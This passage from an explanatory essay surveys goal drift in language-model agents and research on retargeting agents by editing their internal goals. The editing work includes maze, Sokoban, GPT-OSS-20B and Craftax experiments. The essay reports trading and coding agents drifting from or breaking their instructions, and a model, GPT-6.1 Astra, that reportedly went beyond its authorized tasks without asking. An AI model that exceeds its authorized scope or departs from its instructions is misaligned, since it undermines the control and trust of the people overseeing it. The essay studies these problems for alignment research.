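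Results with contradictory orders are harder to interpret. When the system prompt asked for profits and the next user message asked for lower emissions, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run. The Gemini models and standard Claude usually followed the user, even though they had resisted indirect pressure to lower emissions, such as critical emails. A model that had adopted the first goal as its own should have resisted both, but a model that was only following orders might treat a direct order as a real change in its instructions and a critical email as irrelevant. The models that followed the user may still have a stable goal but give the user's orders more authority than the experimenters assumed.

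Ambiguity also led GPT-5-mini to drift when the prompt didn't explicitly state that its budget included the stocks it already held. When the prompt did, the model consistently followed its goal. Menon and colleagues suggest that the model may have been unsure what the goal required, or may have interpreted it to fit preferences it already had.

Other evidence suggests that an agent's existing preferences also affect whether it follows a stated goal. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) found that coding agents were more likely to break an instruction when it conflicted with security or privacy than when it protected them. This is consistent with agents having some fixed aims of their own, which a prompt can only partly override. However, one of the three models drifted away from privacy instead.

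A drift score combines several different failures. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two of them. In *commitment drift*, the goal is missing from the agent's later context, as when a delivery agent forgets its errand. In *binding drift*, the goal and its object are both present but the agent no longer connects them, as when it remembers the errand, a cup and a book but not which object to bring. Some of the trading agents fit neither description, because they identified the new goal and invested new money accordingly but didn't sell their old stocks.

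An agent can also keep its stated goal but exceed the limits that came with it. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal tests in which the model tended to go beyond the scope of its authorized tasks without asking for further instructions.

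## Could an agent be aligned by editing its goal?

A goal given in a prompt or instruction may only partly determine what an agent does, so developers could try to set the goal inside the agent instead. They might do this because they described the goal badly in training, the agent learned a different goal from the one they intended, or they have since changed their minds.

### Retargeting the search

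Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, puts this idea in its simplest form and calls it "Just Retarget the Search". The proposal makes two assumptions about a trained network. One is that the network contains a general-purpose search process, which looks for ways to reach whatever target it receives. The other is that the network has a concept that matches the goal people want it to have, such as "what the user intends". Engineers with good enough tools for reading and altering networks would then:

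1. Find the concept.
2. Find the search process.
3. Make the concept the target of the search.

The delivery planner is an easy case, because overwriting "cup" with "book" in its target slot changes its goal and leaves its map unchanged. For a more capable agent, engineers would have to write in a goal closer to "what the customer wants".

Researchers often split alignment into two problems. *Outer alignment* is choosing a goal that would be good to pursue. *Inner alignment* is making sure the agent pursues this goal and not another that fits its training equally well. The CoinRun agent was pursuing the wrong goal in this sense when it ran past the coin. With retargeting, engineers would set the goal directly instead of relying on training to produce it, which would solve the inner problem but not the outer one. Wentworth would not trust the method with a superintelligence, because a slightly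 wrong target could then be disastrous.

According to the post, some targets would probably also be easier to write than others, and networks may be more likely to have a usable concept of user intention than of human values. Engineers would probably have to repeat the edit throughout training, because the agent might otherwise become misaligned before they edited its goal.

### What the edit requires

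An edit can completely change an agent's goal only if the agent meets three requirements. Zero-shot retasking provides stronger evidence for some of these than for others.

| Requirement | In the delivery agent | What success on new goals shows |
|---|---|---|
| There is a place to write the goal | A slot that holds "cup" | The goal input is such a place, but there may be no single one inside the network |
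| All goal-directed behaviour depends on that place | No separate habit of collecting keys | The goal prevailed in the situations tested |
| The agent's own concepts can express the intended goal | A concept of what the customer wants, as well as of cups | The agent can express the goals tested, and perhaps similar ones |

To meet the third requirement, an engineer who wants to write "book" into a network also has to know which pattern of activity stands for a book in that network. *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* (2024) calls this problem *ontology identification* and treats it as separate from the difficulty of choosing the right goal. An agent with a goal input has already learned during training to translate that input into its own representations.

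### A maze network that tracks cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for a goal inside a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner of the maze. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner.

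The researchers first checked whether they could predict this choice. In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes divided at a fork, the network reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A formula based on three distances predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy. One of them, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, helped predict the choice even after they accounted for the number of steps. An efficient planner would choose based only on the number of steps. The network seems to have had two tendencies, one of which grew stronger when the cheese was nearby in the image.

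About halfway through the network, its activity forms 128 grids called *channels*, each laid out like a coarse map of the maze. In 11 of them, the activity marked where the cheese was. To test what these channels do, Mini and colleagues replaced their activity with activity from another maze. This changed the network's most likely action at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not only, through the location of the cheese.

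The researchers could also redirect the agent by manually raising one of the 32,768 numbers at a single point in its network. The agent then often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. Sometimes the edit had no effect, particularly when the new target was far from the agent's usual route to the corner.

To measure control over the whole maze, the researchers removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn, and averaged the probability of the correct action over the steps of the direct path. The average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These are probabilities per step, not success rates. At 0.695 per step, the network would follow a ten-step path without a mistake only about 3% of the time, although it could stray and still reach the target. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, which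 suggests that the network also tracks cheese through circuits the researchers had not found.

It isn't clear that these edits changed the agent's goal. The channels encode the location of the cheese, which is a fact about the maze, so raising the activity at an empty square may be like giving the agent a false belief that cheese is there. Mini and colleagues also subtracted the activity that the cheese had added, and this usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Such edits can send the agent to many places, but they can't give it a goal that isn't a place.

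### Sokoban agents that plan their routes

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares, and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game from rewards alone, without an explicit world model. The agent's memory has a separate location for each square of the board, which makes the memory unusually easy to read.

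Researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, the predictions formed routes that connected boxes to targets. When they made the agent stand still for five steps before moving, the routes became more accurate, as they would if the agent were using the time to plan.

The researchers then altered the plans. They designed levels in which the agent, or one of its boxes, could take either a short route or a long one. They added the pattern for "never" at squares on the short route, and the pattern for the long route's first direction at its start. An edit counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table compares these edits with edits that used random patterns of similar size, over 200 levels of each kind.

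| Layer edited | Agent's route | Agent's route, random patterns | Box's route | Box's route, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism in a network of this kind. Some of its connections encode how each action changes a position, which is part of a transition model. The network uses these connections to extend routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. If a route runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so another route can take over.

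Of the trained networks discussed so far, this one comes closest to having the search process that Wentworth assumes. It can also cope with some changes to its world. Bush and colleagues show examples in which the agent formed plans on boards with extra boxes and targets, and on boards where walls appeared or disappeared, much as the delivery planner finds a way round a locked door. (They report these as examples, without a success rate.)

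But all of these edits changed the agent's route but not its goal, since the boxes still ended up on the targets. The agent doesn't need to store the targets as a replaceable goal, because it can see them on the board and was only trained to put boxes on them. An engineer might be able to insert a false target, like the false cheese in the maze, but the results give no reason to expect a stored goal that could be edited from "put boxes on targets" to "keep boxes away from walls". A network can therefore search flexibly for routes even when its goal is fixed.

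### A language model that walks through a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, as it moved through grids written as text. Its task, given in the prompt, was to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible.

The researchers used probes to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its internal activity. On 11-by-11 grids, a probe with a hidden layer identified 75.7% of the squares correctly, but a linear probe identified only 39.1%. The recovered maps usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but showed walls poorly. The linear probe's low accuracy is a bad sign for editing. The simplest edits, like those in the Sokoban experiments, add a fixed pattern to the activity, which may not work on information that isn't stored linearly.

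On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the map recovered by the probe, so many failures may have come from an inaccurate map rather than a missing goal. But the recovered maps are only approximate. Averaged over grid sizes, 82.5% of all moves were optimal on the recovered map, compared with about 87% on the real grid, so the model's actions must depend on details that the probe missed.

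Plans were harder to recover than maps. The best probe used activity recorded just before the model began to reason in writing. It predicted the next move 41.5% of the time and the next five moves 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing five moves at random. After the model had reasoned, accuracy on the next move rose to 66.5%, while information about the map became harder to recover.

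The researchers also tried to change the model's actions. They ran it on a second grid, where the agent or the goal had moved and a different action was correct, and copied activity from that run into the original one. Copying a single layer never changed the action in 456 attempts. Copying every layer at once did, but replacing all the activity that represents a grid is close to showing the model a different grid. Although the goal's location could be read from a single layer, no single layer they tested controlled how the model used it.

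### A game agent with goals in its weights

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025), a forum post, describes preliminary research meant to test Wentworth's proposal in a richer setting. The agent plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, and earns rewards for many achievements, including gathering materials, making tools and fighting monsters. Making a pickaxe requires a crafting table, which requires wood, so an agent might benefit from keeping track of its current goal.

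Probes could predict which item the agent would gather or make next, but probes given only the game state did just as well, because the right next step was often obvious from the agent's surroundings and inventory. Adding the patterns the probes found to the agent's activity did not make it pursue other goals.

Changing the weights worked much better. The researcher retrained copies of the agent, rewarding each for only one thing, such as killing cows or placing stone on water, and then moved the most-changed weights from each copy into the original agent. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original agent to match the retrained copy's performance. When the agent received the weights for two goals, it mostly pursued both.

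This result resembles those of the searches for subnetworks, which also found weights tied to particular tasks. Each new goal needed its own retraining before there was anything to transfer, so this is not a slot that accepts any goal. In the post's interpretation, the result is a set of "goal-conditioned reflexes", and the transferred weights strengthen habits the agent already had.

### Would a retaskable agent be easier to edit?

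The maze and Sokoban agents each had one task, and the Craftax agent had no goal input. Training probably did little to favor a replaceable goal variable in any of them, so these results may understate what editing could do in a goal-conditioned agent. Sending all goals through one variable saves storage, as described earlier, so training may favor that design in a goal-conditioned agent. The goal input also already controls which goal the agent pursues, so engineers could start there and trace where its signal goes.

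Critics in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* doubt that efficient agents search in such a general way. One of them gives the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with specialized methods for judging which moves are likely to win. If someone changed its goal to having as many pawns as possible, the search would still run, but those methods and its tables of solved endgames would be of little use, so the program would pursue the new goal badly.

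Wentworth replies that a search can also produce shortcuts that work for any goal. Suppose the cup is 6 squares east and 8 squares north of the delivery planner. By ignoring the walls, the planner gets a straight-line distance of 10 squares, and no real route can be shorter. It can use such estimates to decide which partial routes to explore first, a method called A* search. It can calculate the same kind of estimate for a book or a lamp, whereas a rule such as "try the kitchen first" speeds up only the search for things that are usually in the kitchen.

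Training on many goals should favour general shortcuts, since they are useful more often. This makes the Stockfish objection weaker for retaskable agents than for specialists, but the objection still applies, because an agent can learn specific shortcuts too and would lose their benefit when its goal was edited. How much this matters depends partly on competition. One critic worries that edited agents would be outcompeted by unedited ones, while another commenter thinks edited agents could be inefficient and still do well enough.

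The debate also covered which target to edit. To fetch a cup from a locked room, a planner may first search for a key, so for a while its target is "key". If engineers overwrote every target, the agent could no longer solve the smaller problems its task depends on. Wentworth proposes editing only the "outermost call", the search that starts all the others.

Editing the target of a retaskable agent's search may not be enough to retarget it. The servant described earlier brings a cup because it has inferred that the customer wants one. If an engineer changes "cup" to "book" in its search, the servant may infer the target again from the customer's order and change it back. To retarget the servant, the engineer would have to find its aim of giving customers what they want. Ordinary orders never change that aim, so zero-shot retasking could succeed perfectly without revealing where it is.

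### What an edit might fail to change

A goal input may only express goals like those in training. The Reacher agent, for example, could receive a fingertip position but not a speed. Editing might avoid this limit, because an engineer could write in a concept that the input can't express. But the agent may have that concept without ever having used it as a target. The maze network must have some information about walls, but nothing in the experiments suggests that an edit could make it seek them out.

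Other tendencies may also remain after the goal is edited. In one test, GPT-OSS-20B moved through grids with a key but no door, so the key was useless. It still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a key on it, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time. The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. Rewriting the goal would probably not remove this tendency, just as new instructions often failed to stop robots from repeating an old task.

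Engineers could respond by weakening unwanted tendencies one at a time. Mini and colleagues had some success with this. In one example, they subtracted the pattern for cheese and added another that drew the network to the corner, and both changes took effect together. But adding the cheese pattern did not make the network more likely to seek cheese, and subtracting the corner pattern did not make it less likely to go to the corner. Engineers also have to know about a tendency before they can weaken it, and some tendencies may appear only in untested situations.

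An edit may redirect an agent without making it competent at the new goal. After researchers replaced π0.5's features, for example, it never completed the other task. The Sokoban agent did complete its levels after an edit, but its goal had stayed the same.

A retaskable agent already has the skills for goals it has pursued successfully through its input, and an edit that reproduces the same internal state should produce the same behaviour. For those goals, however, developers could usually just change the input. Editing would be most valuable for goals that the input cannot express, and success through the input is no direct evidence that the agent would be competent at those.

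### Changing the input, the activity or the weights

Developers therefore have three ways to set a goal, each with different requirements and risks.

| Method | What developers need | Results so far | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the input | An input that can express the goal | Works well for many goals close to training, and poorly in many robot tests | Other tendencies override the instruction |
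| Edit the activity | The place where the agent holds its goal, and the code it uses there | Partial control of the maze network and strong control of Sokoban routes, but no effect from single layers of GPT-OSS-20B | The goal also acts through circuits that nobody found |
| Retrain the weights | Rewards or examples that separate the intended goal from others | Produced agents that pursued new goals in Craftax | The agent learns a different goal that fits the same data |

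Changing the input takes the least work and is the easiest method to check, because anyone can read the instruction. It is the natural first choice when an agent has followed similar instructions reliably. It works poorly when the agent has learned to respond to instructions in the wrong way, because every new instruction passes through the same faulty process.

Editing the activity could reach that process without new training data, but the edit lasts only while someone keeps applying it. In the Sokoban experiments, the researchers had to suppress the short route again at every step. Such an edit is easy to undo, which is useful in research, but a deployed agent would depend on the editing software never failing.

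Retraining makes a lasting change and can teach the agent skills it lacks. The Craftax result suggests that the change can be small, since at most 1% of the weights accounted for most of the effect. But retraining brings back the inner alignment problem that Wentworth hoped to avoid, and it may leave older preferences in place, as Brown and Young found in their mazes.

A commenter on Wentworth's post suggests that developers could avoid writing a goal into the network by reading the target of the agent's search during training and starting again with different settings if it was wrong. They would need to be sure that the target they read is the one that controls the agent. The GPT-OSS-20B experiments show that a probe can easily find a goal's location somewhere in the network where changing it has no effect.
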